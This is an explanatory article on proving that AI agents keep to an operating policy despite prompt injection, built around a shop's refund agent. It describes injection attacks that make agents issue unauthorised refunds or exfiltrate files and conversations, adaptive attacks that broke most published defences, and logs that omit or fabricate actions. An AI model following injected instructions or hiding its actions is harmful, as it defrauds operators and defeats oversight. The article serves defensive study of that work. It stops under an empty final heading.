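# Proofs that an AI agent kept to its policy, and whether they survive prompt injection

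## AI agents, operating policies and injected instructions

An AI agent consists of a language model and a program that runs the model in a loop and carries out the actions it requests. Companies use agents to answer customers, sort inboxes, write software and move money. A company that deploys one usually gives it an operating policy, a set of rules on what the agent may do, written in ordinary prose or a formal language. Agents also read material that outsiders wrote, such as emails and web pages. An outsider can plant text there that the model follows as if the company had written it, which security researchers call prompt injection. Several research groups and vendors now offer methods to prove, by mathematics or by cryptography, that an agent kept to its policy anyway.

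### The agent loop

A shop might let an AI agent handle refunds. *Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit* (Saboo and Dong, 2026) includes the code for one such agent, which reads a customer's request, works out any deductions, writes the refund to a database and returns a receipt. Suppose the shop's operating policy has three rules.

- Total refunds on an order never exceed its price.
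- Money returns only to the original card.
- A refund above $200 needs a person's approval.

A customer emails to say that a $149 order arrived damaged. The loop then runs like this:

1. The program assembles the *context*, which is all the text the model will see. It holds the system prompt (the shop's standing instructions, here including the three rules), a description of the available tools, and the customer's email.
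2. The model reads the context and produces text. The text is either a reply to the customer or a *tool call*, a structured request to act with named arguments: refund this order, $149, to this card.
3. The program parses the tool call and executes it against the shop's database or payment system.
4. The program appends the result to the context and goes back to step 2, until the model produces a final reply instead of another tool call.

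The full sequence of inputs, tool calls and outputs in one task is a *run*.

In all of this, the model only produces text, and the program moves the money. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, draws its security boundary between the two. If a *monitor*, a trusted program outside the model that allows or denies each tool call, blocks a prohibited action before it executes, the paper does not count it as a violation. On this view, which requests take effect matters more than what the model was manipulated into requesting.

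### Prompt injection

Suppose the customer's email also contains a demand for a $10,000 refund in text that a human clerk can't see. If the model treats that text as an instruction and requests the refund, the injection has succeeded, and a program that executes whatever the model requests will pay it.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) distinguishes two forms of prompt injection. In a *direct* injection, the agent's user tries to override the higher-priority instructions of the developer or the system prompt. In an *indirect* injection, the malicious instructions are in third-party content that the agent reads during another task. Saboo and Dong's example is direct because the attacker types the $10,000 demand into the conversation. An indirect version would be hidden text in an email that the agent processes. The distinction is less clear for a refund desk, where the customer is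 both the person being served and an outsider. In either form, the person who wrote the injected text has no authority over the shop's refund policy.

Indirect injections have worked against real products. Lecture slides from UT Austin cite EchoLeak, in which a single email made Microsoft Copilot send out files. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a case in which the ChatGPT app for macOS saved an injection from a document or website to its long-term memory, then sent all of the user's later conversations to the attacker's server.

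A language model can't reliably ignore instructions that come from the wrong place, because nothing in its input strictly separates instructions from data. Older software had the same problem and mostly solved it. A database that receives a command and a customer's name as one string can execute part of the name as a command, so programmers send the two separately and the database never interprets the name. Processors do something similar when they mark regions of memory as non-executable. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explains that a language model instead takes trusted and untrusted text as a single stream of tokens and processes them together. Developers can put markers around the untrusted text and train the model to respect them, but the markers are also tokens in that stream, and training gives the model only a tendency to respect them.

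A second difficulty, which better labelling would not remove, is that the agent is *supposed* to act on the email. Both "My order arrived damaged, please refund me" and the hidden demand for $10,000 are requests from an outsider. They differ in what the sender is entitled to, which the agent can't determine from the wording. Telling them apart is harder still when the attacker supplies a plausible reason. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation con artists use on people, more than crude commands to override earlier instructions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* conjectures that persistent attackers will always evade defences that rely on the model to separate instructions from data. This is unproven, though the record so far gives it a good deal of support.

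### How often injections succeed

The most damaging evidence in that record comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere. It covers twelve published defences, ten aimed at prompt injection and two mainly at jailbreaks (attempts by the user to get forbidden output from a model). Some add protective wording to the prompt, some train the model on known attacks, some use a separate detector to check the model's input or output, and some plant a secret signal that an injection should disturb. Most of their developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but in tests that mostly used fixed collections of old attacks or generic automated attacks that took no account of the defence.

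Nasr and colleagues instead used *adaptive* attackers, who know there is a defence and keep adjusting their attacks until one works. Attack success rates rose above 90% against most of the twelve defences. Against two prompt-based defences, they rose from as low as 1% with the fixed attacks to over 95%, and against a model specially trained to resist injection, from 2% to 96%. The most resistant of the four detectors let 71% of attacks through. The team also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. On a selected subset of scenarios, the participants collectively broke every one, while the automated search broke 69%.

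These attackers had large computing budgets and often some feedback from the defence, which a stranger emailing a shop would lack. They also attacked models from 2025, and current models do far better on fixed attacks, as two system cards (developers' safety reports on their models) from early September 2026 show. Both use a benchmark that the security firm Gray Swan built with the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and model developers. It replays about 1,800 attacks that people devised in public competitions. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a single attempt succeeds against that model 0.1% of the time, and when an attacker makes fifteen attempts, at least one succeeds 1.0% of the time. OpenAI reports 8.5% within fifteen attempts for GPT-6 Astra.

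Anthropic also had Gray Swan run an adaptive attacker against its models on 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each, and the results were inconsistent with those of the other test.

| Model | Reported by | Fixed attacks: a success within 15 attempts | Adaptive attacker, coding: successful attempts | Coding scenarios broken, of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 1.0% | 9.26% | 31 |
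| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 6.5% | 9.70% | 31 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 4.8% | 2.68% | 27 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 8.5% | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 27.0% | – | – |

Fable 5.1 does better than Opus 5 against the fixed attacks but worse against the adaptive attacker. The contrast between the two tests is sharper on coding tasks alone, where Fable 5.1 yields to the fixed attacks 0.3% of the time within fifteen attempts, but the adaptive attacker got through at least once in 31 of 40 scenarios. Adding Anthropic's injection probes, which inspect tool results before the model acts on them, reduced that to 18. Anthropic warns that fixed benchmarks can give a false sense of security. It also says its adaptive test is deliberately permissive, because real attackers rarely know the deployment they are attacking and repeated attempts raise their chance of getting caught. A refund desk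 that answers anyone's email is closer to the permissive case than most deployments, because a fraudster can write as often as they like and see whether the money arrives.

The fixed rates also change with the collection of attacks. On an earlier edition of the Gray Swan benchmark, Opus 5's rate within fifteen attempts was 2.0%, in figures that Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reproduces. The September card reports 4.8% for the same model, with nine more scenarios, 670 more attacks and a slightly different test set-up.

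The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on browser agents running Opus 5 failed in all 129 test scenarios. This is good news for users, but a weak guarantee. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, zero successes would be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%. Attackers look for cases the testers missed, so even that bound may not hold in practice. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) makes the general point that benchmarks cannot show that no attack succeeds.

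### Why a rule in the system prompt proves nothing

A developer can give the refund agent its policy by writing the three rules into the system prompt. The rules are then in the same stream of tokens as the customer's email, and the email can outweigh them in its effect on the model's output. Saboo and Dong argue that "Never refund more than the order total" is a soft constraint in a system prompt, because an injection can bypass it, a later edit of the prompt can weaken it, and a new version of the model may respond to it differently.

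A written policy can reduce violations, sometimes by a lot, but it doesn't eliminate them. In tests designed to be hard, OpenAI examined a rule close to the shop's third. It placed models in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, first without and then with a written policy telling the model when to stop and get the user's approval. With the policy, the share of runs with an unauthorised transaction fell from 38.0% to 7.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 6.8% to 4.3% for GPT-6 Astra.

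A low rate does not rescue the argument either. Suppose an injected email succeeds 0.1% of the time, Fable 5.1's figure for a single attempt, and suppose for simplicity that attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of a thousand such emails succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. (Real attempts are not independent, and the benchmark's attacks are stronger than average, so this is an illustration and not a forecast.)

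"No refund ever exceeds the order's price" is a claim about every run, including runs on emails that nobody has written yet. A sentence in the prompt changes how likely the model is to request a $10,000 refund, but not what the program does once it receives the request. If the program executes every well-formed tool call, no prompt can rule out a run that pays $10,000 on a $149 order. OpenAI has conceded much the same about defences in general, stating that "the nature of prompt injection makes deterministic security guarantees challenging" (quoted in VentureBeat).

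### Two kinds of proof

A *formal proof* is a machine-checkable derivation showing that a mathematical model of a system has a stated property. Formal proofs are attractive here because one proof can cover infinitely many cases, including every email a customer could write. In a recent example, Dongol describes an agent and its monitor in the language of Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks each step of a proof. His definitions and proofs run to about 31,600 lines. His main theorem concerns agents that fix their plan before reading anything untrusted. If the monitor permanently withdraws every tool an injection could call, no later than the first untrusted read, then injections can leak only secrets that the agent's own task would have disclosed anyway.

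The theorem assumes, among other things, that each injection triggers a single tool call and that the model follows injections on a schedule fixed in advance. Dongol also limits it to leaks, so it does not cover injections that make an agent act without revealing anything, as with the $10,000 refund. Even if a shop met every condition, the theorem would not show whether its refunds stay within the rules.

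A *cryptographic proof* is data that convinces a verifier that a statement holds, under stated assumptions about cryptography or hardware. It usually concerns one particular event, which people can then check without trusting whoever reports it. The most familiar example is a digital signature. Saboo and Dong have their agent sign each refund with a key held in secure hardware, so that if someone later changes $149 to $10,000 in the database, the signature no longer matches and an audit finds the change. The signature shows that the holder of the key approved this exact record, but not that the record obeys the policy, because an agent fooled by an injection will still produce a valid signature for a $10,000 refund. Proving stronger statements requires other tools, such as attestation, in which hardware or its platform signs a statement identifying the exact program that ran, or zero-knowledge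 proofs, which reveal nothing beyond the truth of the statement proved.

Both kinds of proof stand or fall by *soundness*, the property that nobody can prove a false statement, or only with negligible probability. For a formal proof this means that the rules of the logic never lead from true assumptions to a false conclusion, and that the checker applies those rules correctly. For most cryptographic proofs the definition involves probability. Let *V* be the verifier's checking procedure and λ the security parameter, roughly the length of the keys. The system is sound if, for every false statement *x* and every attacker whose computing time grows at most polynomially in λ,

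Pr[the attacker finds a proof π such that *V*(*x*, π) accepts] ≤ ε(λ),

where ε(λ) eventually shrinks faster than 1/λᶜ for every constant *c*. Designers often aim for something like 2⁻¹²⁸, about 3 in 10³⁹. Besides the size of that number, what separates it from a benchmark score is the phrase "every attacker". Nasr and colleagues point to the same contrast: cryptographers define security over all attackers within a computational limit, whereas a test of a model covers only the attackers somebody tried. The guarantee still depends on its assumptions, and if the underlying cryptography or hardware breaks, so does the bound.

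Soundness also covers only the statement being proved. A shop could produce a valid cryptographic proof that its system prompt contained all three refund rules when the agent paid out $10,000, but that proof would not show that the agent followed them.

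## Stating exactly what is to be proved

"Our refund agent provably follows its policy" is too vague to prove or refute. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) adapts a test from professional auditing. Before anyone opens the records, a claim must specify the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records that would settle the claim and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. "Our agent is safe" fails this test, while "Every refund the agent paid in March complied with version 3 of the refund policy" needs only a list of records and a decision rule to pass.

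Even precise claims differ a great deal in what they cover. At least four of them go by the name of proven compliance.

### Four claims

The broadest claim is that *every possible run of a modelled system obeys the policy*. An engineer supplies a formal proof about a model of the monitor. Anyone with the proof checker can verify the proof, but they must also judge whether the model resembles the real shop. In *Tether*, Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026) do this for coding agents. They write policies in Lean 4, a programming language that doubles as a proof checker, and prove that a policy preserves some invariant, such as no network access after the agent reads a sensitive file. For the refund agent, the theorem would be that the monitor never lets total refunds exceed the order's price, whatever sequence of tool calls the agent makes.

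The word "modelled" matters because the *Tether* guarantees hold only as far as the software correctly translates what a command does into the abstract actions that the policy mentions. *PerMIT* (2026), which proves integrity theorems about agents' memory, likewise warns that the checker certifies the formal statements but not their match with a deployed system. If the shop's payment system has a second way to issue refunds and the model omits it, money can be paid out that way in breach of the policy even though the theorem is true.

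A narrower claim is that *this action satisfied the policy*. The agent or its operator proves it, and the payment gateway verifies the proof before paying, or an auditor does so later. The proof would establish that this $149 refund, on this order and to this card, met the three rules, but nothing about the next refund. *AgentProof*, a small demonstration by the GitHub user dvelton, proves that a whole log of actions complies with a policy without revealing the policy. Its documentation lists what remains unproved, including which model ran, what the prompt contained, and "that the agent ran the policy at all", so a log could comply by luck.

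Customers might instead want to know that *this named check ran*. Here the developer is the prover and the user is the verifier. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) run a published guardrail inside a protected area of a cloud machine. The platform then issues an attestation that covers the program, the input and the response. A customer of the shop could confirm that the advertised refund check handled their email, but not that the check was any good. Jin and colleagues warn against presenting such a proof as a proof of safety.

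Finally, a company that hosts models can prove to the shop that *this named model produced this output*. This is useful to a shop that pays for an expensive model and suspects it is getting a cheap one, but it provides almost no evidence that refunds follow the shop's policy. If an injected email leads the model to request a $10,000 refund, the proof is still valid because the named model did produce that request.

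### Three adversaries

The shop worries mostly about an outsider who injects text. Its customers and its bank also have to worry about the shop, since a developer can advertise a check and then skip it, perhaps to save money or avoid delays. All of them may also have to worry about the host, who runs the machine and could alter the program, its memory or its records.

| Claim | Outsider who injects text | Developer who skips the check | Host who tampers with the machine |
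|---|---|---|---|
| Every possible run of the modelled system obeys the policy | Yes, if the deployed system matches the model | No: the theorem holds even if nobody switches the monitor on | No: the model assumes an unaltered monitor |
| This action satisfied the policy | Yes, for this action, if the facts it rests on are true | Yes, if the gateway refuses actions that lack a proof | Partly: the host can't forge a sound cryptographic proof, but may execute something else |
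| This named check ran | Only as well as the check itself resists the attack | Yes | Only if the hardware keeps the host out |
| This named model produced this output | No | Only against a swapped model | Only against a swapped model or altered output, and only if the proof doesn't rely on the host |

Published threat models differ accordingly. Sistla and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the full policy and can issue any command, but cannot bypass or alter the monitor. Jin and colleagues assume a dishonest or careless developer, and trust Amazon's cloud platform to identify the program correctly and guard the signing keys. Their proof therefore doesn't protect against a dishonest Amazon, or against an injection that the guardrail fails to detect. A buyer who reads "cryptographically proven" should ask whom the proof is supposed to stop.

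### An authorisation claim as a relation

A proof that one refund is allowed is worth stealing, because an attacker could try to attach it to another refund. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, therefore write the claim as a relation between a public statement *x*, which the verifier sees, and a private witness *w*, which only the prover needs to know. In slightly simplified notation, the public statement is

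*x* = (*id*, *u*, *v*, *pid*, *n*, *t*).

Here *id* identifies the agent, and *u* is a hash, or short fingerprint, of the request. The request includes the tool, the order and the amount. The value *v* is a hash of the context, which holds any other facts the policy depends on, such as how much the shop has already refunded. The value *pid* is a hash of the policy's code and version number, *n* is a number used only once, and *t* is a timestamp.

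The witness contains the agent's secret key *sk*, some randomness ρ, the agent's private attributes *a*, and the full request *q* and context *c*. The relation *R*(*x*, *w*) holds exactly when

Commit(*sk*, ρ) = *id*,  *H*(*q*) = *u*,  *H*(*c*) = *v*,  and  *P*(*a*, *q*, *c*) = 1,

where Commit ties the identifier to the key without revealing the key, *H* is the hash function, and *P* is the policy that *pid* identifies, with 1 meaning "allowed".

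Each part blocks a different theft:

- Without *id*, an agent with no right to issue refunds could present the refund agent's proof.
- Without *u*, a customer could obtain a proof for $149 and attach it to a request for $10,000.
- Without *v*, a proof from before any refund would still count after the shop had returned the full price.
- Without *pid*, a proof made under an old policy with a $20,000 approval limit would pass under the current one.

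The gateway also keeps a list of every *n* it has accepted, so the same proof can't be used to get two refunds. This list isn't part of the cryptography, so someone who takes over the gateway could reuse a proof, but the proof would still bind the agent, request and policy.

This is a design more than a finished result. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández give informal security arguments and leave the full ones to future work. Their prototype omits the context hash and leaves the policy version out of the public statement. The shop's first rule depends on earlier refunds, so the prototype alone couldn't show that a refund obeys it.

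### Authorised does not mean executed

Suppose the gateway accepts a valid proof for a $149 refund and the payment program then sends $10,000. The proof is still valid, because the prover computed it from a description of the request before the payment happened, and it does not constrain what the program does afterwards. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández state formally that Verify(*x*, π) = 1 does not imply *q*(executed) = *q*(authorised).

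Timing can cause the same gap even when the payment program works correctly. Two $149 refund requests for the same order might reach the gateway together. The shop hasn't refunded anything yet, so each request is allowed and gets a valid proof. The shop then pays both, refunding $298 on a $149 order. To prevent this, the system has to check the total and reserve the money in one indivisible step.

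Evidence of execution needs something that watches the action happen. In the design by Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Proof of Execution*, a gateway approves or denies each action, a separate component carries it out, and a recorder signs each event and chains it to the one before. A validator then checks the record, for example that each effect has an approval covering it and that no effect follows a denial. Rhodes and Kang carefully distinguish these checks on the record from what a shop actually wants to know, namely what the system did. They bound the chance that an attacker gets a violation past the validator by

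negl(λ) + ε(unrecorded) + ε(undeclared) + ε(clock).

The first term covers broken signatures and hashes, and longer keys make it negligible. Longer keys don't reduce the other terms, which are the chances that an effect never enters the record, that a step depends on an undeclared input, and that the recorder's clock runs backwards. For a refund desk, the unrecorded effect is the most serious risk, because a thief with a leaked payment credential can issue refunds that leave no entry for the validator to reject. Rhodes and Kang prove that every payment has an entry if only one component can move money and it must wait for the recorder's signed acknowledgement before each payment. This guarantee depends heavily on keeping one credential secure. Their prototype's validator rejected every altered record and every recorded bypass in 10,000 trials of each. They present this as confirmation that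 the mechanism works, not that it is secure.

What can be proved also depends on who writes the record. A signed log written by the shop might show two proper refunds. The log would be identical whether those were the only refunds or the agent also paid out $10,000 and left it out. Zhao uses this reasoning to prove that no sound rule can confirm "every refund complied" from records that only the audited party writes. Confirming the claim requires an independent record that would show any violation, such as the card processor's, but a single authenticated refund above the order's price can refute it. Zhao cites an experiment in which a tamper-evident log that an agent's own software kept about itself exposed none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside that software exposed all of them.

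Wang (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions*, tries to keep the evidence from before and after the payment together in an *action certificate*. The certificate describes the action and the authority behind it. It also holds receipts from automatic checks and human approvals, material for replaying the decision, and integrity references such as hashes. The software adds to it at five checkpoints: when it decides whether the action is admissible, opens the record, notes its assumptions, seeks approval, and records the outcome. A blocked refund also gets a certificate, as evidence that it did not execute. The paper takes its name from proof-carrying code, in which a program comes with a machine-checkable proof, but Wang's "proof" is evidence that a reviewer can replay, not a mathematical derivation.

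The certificate also records whether an approval could have stopped the action. Some systems pause before acting, while others only report afterwards. If a manager sees a $500 refund only after it has been paid, the refund has broken the shop's third rule. In Wang's test on 96 recorded cases, the system chose the expected response every time, but only about 52% of the expected receipts were present, because some of the systems tested report only after the fact. Wang withholds the cases, so outsiders can't check the perfect score.

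### What a monitor can enforce by watching one run

Some policies are beyond any monitor, however well someone builds it. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out which. Let *S* be the set of all runs that a system could produce. A security policy, in Schneider's very general definition, is any yes-or-no condition on *S*. A monitor sees only the run in front of it and stops that run if the next step would break the rules, so it can enforce a policy only if the policy has the form

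*S* complies if and only if every run σ in *S* passes a test *p*(σ).

The two further conditions are that once a run fails the test, it must still fail however it continues, and that every failure must show up after finitely many steps. Policies that meet all three conditions are *safety properties*, which rule out some identifiable bad event.

The shop's first rule is one of these. The monitor for a $149 order stores a number *T*, the total refunded so far, which starts at 0. When the agent requests a refund of *r* dollars, the monitor checks whether *T* + *r* ≤ 149. If so, it allows the refund and adds *r* to *T*. Otherwise, it blocks the request. The rules about cards and approvals work similarly, since the monitor can judge each from the request and what came before it.

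"Every customer with a valid claim eventually gets their money" is not a safety property. A monitor can never declare a violation, because a payment could still come however long the customer has waited. Adding a 24-hour deadline makes it a safety property, but a monitor still can't enforce it, because it can block actions but can't stop the deadline from passing. An injection that makes the agent ignore every refund request would therefore get past a monitor that only blocks actions.

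A test on single runs can't capture a secrecy policy either, but for a different reason. Suppose the shop keeps a private fraud score for each customer, low or high, and the agent replies either "paid" or "under review". The policy is that the reply must reveal nothing about the score. If all four combinations of score and reply can occur, the system complies, because a customer who sees either reply can't rule out either score. Any test on single runs that captured the policy would therefore have to accept all four runs.

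If we remove two of these runs, leaving only a low score with "paid" and a high score with "under review", the reply reveals whether the score was low or high. A test that checks each run separately would still pass this smaller system, because both remaining runs passed before. No such test can be right about both systems, because whether a reply leaks the score depends on what the agent would have said had the score been different.

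A monitor can protect a secret by enforcing a stricter rule than secrecy, such as "send the customer nothing after reading the fraud score". This rule stops replies from revealing the score, but it also blocks many harmless ones. Proving secrecy itself requires reasoning about all the agent's possible runs together, as in proofs of noninterference, which show roughly that changing a secret changes nothing an outsider can see.

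### Why a proof could survive injection

Nasr and colleagues broke most of the defences they attacked, so it may seem odd that anyone expects a proof to hold. The argument for it doesn't require the model to resist anything. It has four premises:

1. Every action passes the check, and executes exactly as checked.
2. The attacker cannot write what the check relies on.
3. The formal policy matches what the shop meant.
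4. The proof system and its code are sound.

If all four are true, no email can cause a refund that breaks the shop's rules, even if the model believes every word of it. An injected request either satisfies the policy or goes nowhere. (It may still satisfy the policy and do harm, for example by winning a $149 refund for an order that arrived intact.)

If an action can avoid the check, the agent may pay the $10,000 through a spare payment key or a forgotten command. Schneider points out that a rule against sending messages works only if its author has identified every way to send one, and some of those ways may be deep inside the system. Similarly, a rule limiting payments works only if its author has identified every way to move money.

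The check relies on the monitor's code, the policy file, order prices, running totals and approvals. If the monitor takes an order's price from the customer's email, an attacker can write "$10,000" there, and the monitor will correctly find that the refund does not exceed that price. The premise must therefore include source integrity, meaning that the values come unaltered from the authoritative record.

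A mistake in translating the policy can be just as expensive. If the shop meant to limit total refunds but the formal version limits only the size of each refund, a customer can collect $149 again and again, each time with a valid proof.

An unsound proof system is worse still, since an attacker may be able to produce an accepted proof for any refund. A lot of code also has to be correct. In *Tether*, Sistla and colleagues have to trust the operating system's kernel, the system-call tracer, the filesystem layer, the network proxy, the translation into abstract actions, and Lean's proof checker, compiler and runtime.

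Checking the proofs again would not reveal a spare payment key, a forged price or a mistranslated rule, because in each case the proofs are valid. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026), a specification for granting an agent permission to take one exact action, is unusually explicit that meeting it does not establish that the human's intent was captured correctly, that the evidence is true, that every action goes through the check, or that the system faithfully executes what it approved. A shop has to establish each of those separately.

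## Turning a written policy into rules a machine can check

A proof of compliance shows that the agent kept to a formal policy, which someone has to write from the shop's three English sentences. The difference between the formal policy and what the shop intended is the *specification gap*. The proof can't close this gap because it covers only the formal policy.

### From three sentences to a formula

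An engineer starts by listing the requirements and the questions each one leaves open, such as whether an order's price includes shipping, or whether refunds that staff issue by hand count towards the total. The engineer then has to take the list back to whoever wrote the policy for answers.

The engineer then fixes a vocabulary of the actions and facts that rules may mention. The refund desk needs one action, refunding *r* dollars on order *o* to card *c*, and four facts:

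- price(*o*), the order's price
- refunded(*o*), the sum the shop has already paid back on it
- card(*o*), the card the customer originally used
- approved(*o*, *r*, *c*), whether a person has approved this exact refund

With this vocabulary, the three rules become one formula:

allowed(*o*, *r*, *c*) ⇔ refunded(*o*) + *r* ≤ price(*o*) ∧ *c* = card(*o*) ∧ (*r* > 200 → approved(*o*, *r*, *c*)).

Here ∧ means "and", and the single arrow means "if … then". The remaining step, validation, is by far the hardest. It means checking whether the formula permits and forbids what the shop intended.

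### The same rule in four languages

Several formal languages can express the shop's first rule, on total refunds. The more expressive languages generally take more human effort to reason about.

*Datalog* represents a policy as facts and rules for deriving further facts. In a dialect with arithmetic, the rule is

```
deny(R) :- request(R, O, Amount), refunded(O, T),
           price(O, P), T + Amount > P.
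```

This rule means "deny request R on order O if the amount plus earlier refunds exceeds the price". Datalog is good at following chains of relations, for example to find out whether a card number came from the order record or from an email. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a system called FORGE that records which events in a run led to which others and applies Datalog rules to the resulting graph.

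*Cedar*, an authorisation language from Amazon Web Services, decides whether someone may perform an action on a resource:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
when { resource.refunded + context.amount <= resource.price };
```

Cedar's tools can check a policy against a list of existing attributes and types, and can flag rules that conflict or never apply. But Cedar evaluates each request separately and keeps no record of earlier ones, so another program has to keep `refunded` up to date. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) describes this as a limitation for agents whose permissions depend on what they did earlier.

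An *SMT formula* (for "satisfiability modulo theories") is input for a solver, which searches for values that make the formula true or proves that there are none. To check the refund policy, an engineer asks for values where

allowed(*o*, *r*, *c*) ∧ refunded(*o*) + *r* > price(*o*).

A solver can prove that a policy never allows a refund that takes the total refunded above the price, or return a counterexample if it does. It can also check whether two versions of a rule are equivalent. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) gives the example of a rule that allows network ports 80 and 443 in production. An AI agent that tidies up the rule can easily lose a bracket and allow port 443 everywhere. Ordinary tests may miss this change, but an equivalence check finds it.

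*Lean*, which Sistla and colleagues used for *Tether*, can also express claims about runs of any length. Let run(*T*, *rs*) be the total refunded after the monitor has processed a list of requests *rs*, starting from *T*:

- run(*T*, empty list) = *T*
- run(*T*, *r* followed by *rs*) = run(*T* + *r*, *rs*) if *T* + *r* ≤ price, and run(*T*, *rs*) otherwise

The theorem is that if *T* ≤ price, then run(*T*, *rs*) ≤ price for every list *rs*. The proof is by induction on the length of *rs*. An empty list leaves the total unchanged, and each further request either adds an amount that the monitor has just checked or adds nothing. A person or a model has to find this proof, and Lean then checks it.

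### A wrong rule with a valid proof

Suppose the shop's policy instead says "Never refund more than the order total", and an engineer translates this as

allowed(*o*, *r*, *c*) ⇔ *r* ≤ price(*o*).

The theorem "every allowed refund is at most the order's price" now follows from the definition. Lean accepts a one-line proof, and an SMT solver finds no counterexample. But the theorem limits each refund separately, so a customer can collect $149 twice on a $149 order.

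More proofs about this rule won't help. It would help to ask a solver whether two refunds, *r*₁ ≤ 149 and *r*₂ ≤ 149, can add up to more than 149. The solver can immediately answer with $149 and $1. But anyone who thinks to ask this has already noticed that the policy limits the total refunded. The mistake may even have been made earlier, in choosing which facts the rules can use. If none of those facts records earlier refunds, *r* ≤ price(*o*) is about the best translation available.

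A rule can also be true because it never applies. Suppose the formal version of the shop's third rule says "if the currency is 'usd' and the amount exceeds 200, a person must have approved the refund", but the payment system writes "USD". The condition is never met, so every run satisfies the rule, including one that pays out $5,000 without approval. Logicians say such a rule holds *vacuously*. A solver can detect a logically impossible condition, such as an amount both above 200 and below 100, but it can't detect this one unless someone specifies which currency codes the payment system uses, because a text field could contain "usd".

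Yu and colleagues ran into a similar problem on AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks. One of their rules prohibited messages to unknown recipients, but it checked an argument called "recipient". Some of the tools it was meant to cover don't have that argument, so the rule never applied to them. In the benchmark's simulated Slack workspace, 15 of 105 attacks got through. With a broader condition, none did, but the agent's success rate on ordinary tasks fell from 57.1% to 14.3%.

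### Letting a model write the rules

NOMOS, the compiler that Yu and colleagues built, automates much of the translation. They tested it on the airline and retail policies in τ²-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents. It works in four passes:

1. Ordinary code splits the policy into clauses.
2. A language model small enough to run on a company's own machines turns each clause into candidate rules, five times over. It can only write "block when" followed by a condition from a fixed vocabulary.
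3. Ordinary code checks each candidate against the list of tools and their arguments, repairs or rejects defective ones, and takes a majority vote across the five attempts.
4. The compiler writes out the surviving rules, each with the sentence it came from.

The third pass only has to compare names, because the vocabulary lists which tools can change each condition and which arguments the condition reads. It needs no theorem prover or solver. For example, the model turned the clause "authenticate the user at the beginning of the conversation" into a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated. The rule also blocked the two lookup tools that do the authenticating, so the agent could never have authenticated a user or used any other tool. The compiler removed those two tools from the rule.

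| Defect in candidate rules | Airline (79 candidates) | Retail (53 candidates) |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks the tool that would lift the block | 0 | 4 |
| Demands the user's confirmation for read-only lookups | 5 | 0 |
| Reads an argument that the tool doesn't have | 8 | 1 |
| Depends on a condition that no available tool can satisfy | 5 | 0 |
| Applies to all tools without good reason | 11 | 2 |
| Total | 29 (37%) | 7 (13%) |

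When Yu and colleagues switched off all the checks on a second set of candidates, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not work. A larger commercial model made two of the same kinds of mistake, so the checks are still needed even with a better translator.

With the compiled rules in force, the share of the agent's state-changing calls that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the retailer. These figures are based on reading the policy as requiring the user to confirm each change separately. If one "yes" can cover several announced changes, the share falls from 36.8% to 2.6% for the airline and from 13.6% to 5.3% for the retailer. Yu and colleagues measured violations with separate hand-written rules, which is much better than grading the compiler with its own output. But if both sets of rules omit a clause, violations of that clause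 are neither prevented nor counted.

Checking names also does little to show whether a rule means the same as the policy. The clause "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" became a rule against using the flight-update tool on any basic economy booking, and it passed every check even though the airline's policy lets these passengers change cabin. In a telecoms policy used during development, the instruction to check that a bill is overdue before requesting payment became a ban on requesting payment while a bill is overdue, which is roughly the opposite.

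NOMOS can catch the telecoms mistake by replaying its rules over recordings of an agent that had no rules. The bad rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs. This method finds rules that block too much, but not rules that permit too much, such as the faulty refund rule *r* ≤ price(*o*), because a missing refusal doesn't show up in a successful run.

Mondl and colleagues use Cedar instead. In their system, a language model generates Cedar rules from an agent's instructions, its tool descriptions and the written policy. Cedar's own tools then check for syntax errors, unknown attributes, contradictions and rules that never apply, while a second language model checks whether the rules match the text. The first model then tries again using the feedback from both.

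Mondl and colleagues tried this on an 88-rule policy for agents that handle medical records. An earlier team had hand-coded 23 of the rules, and the new system covered more, with some extra rules transcribed from that team's software. When replayed over recorded runs, the Cedar policy blocked between 94% and 100% of runs that attempted to change a record, depending on the test condition. It blocked this many on ordinary tasks as well as adversarial ones, and a policy that prohibited all changes would have scored 100%. The study set out to measure coverage, not usefulness, so its results don't show whether the policy blocked the right changes.

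### How often translations are correct

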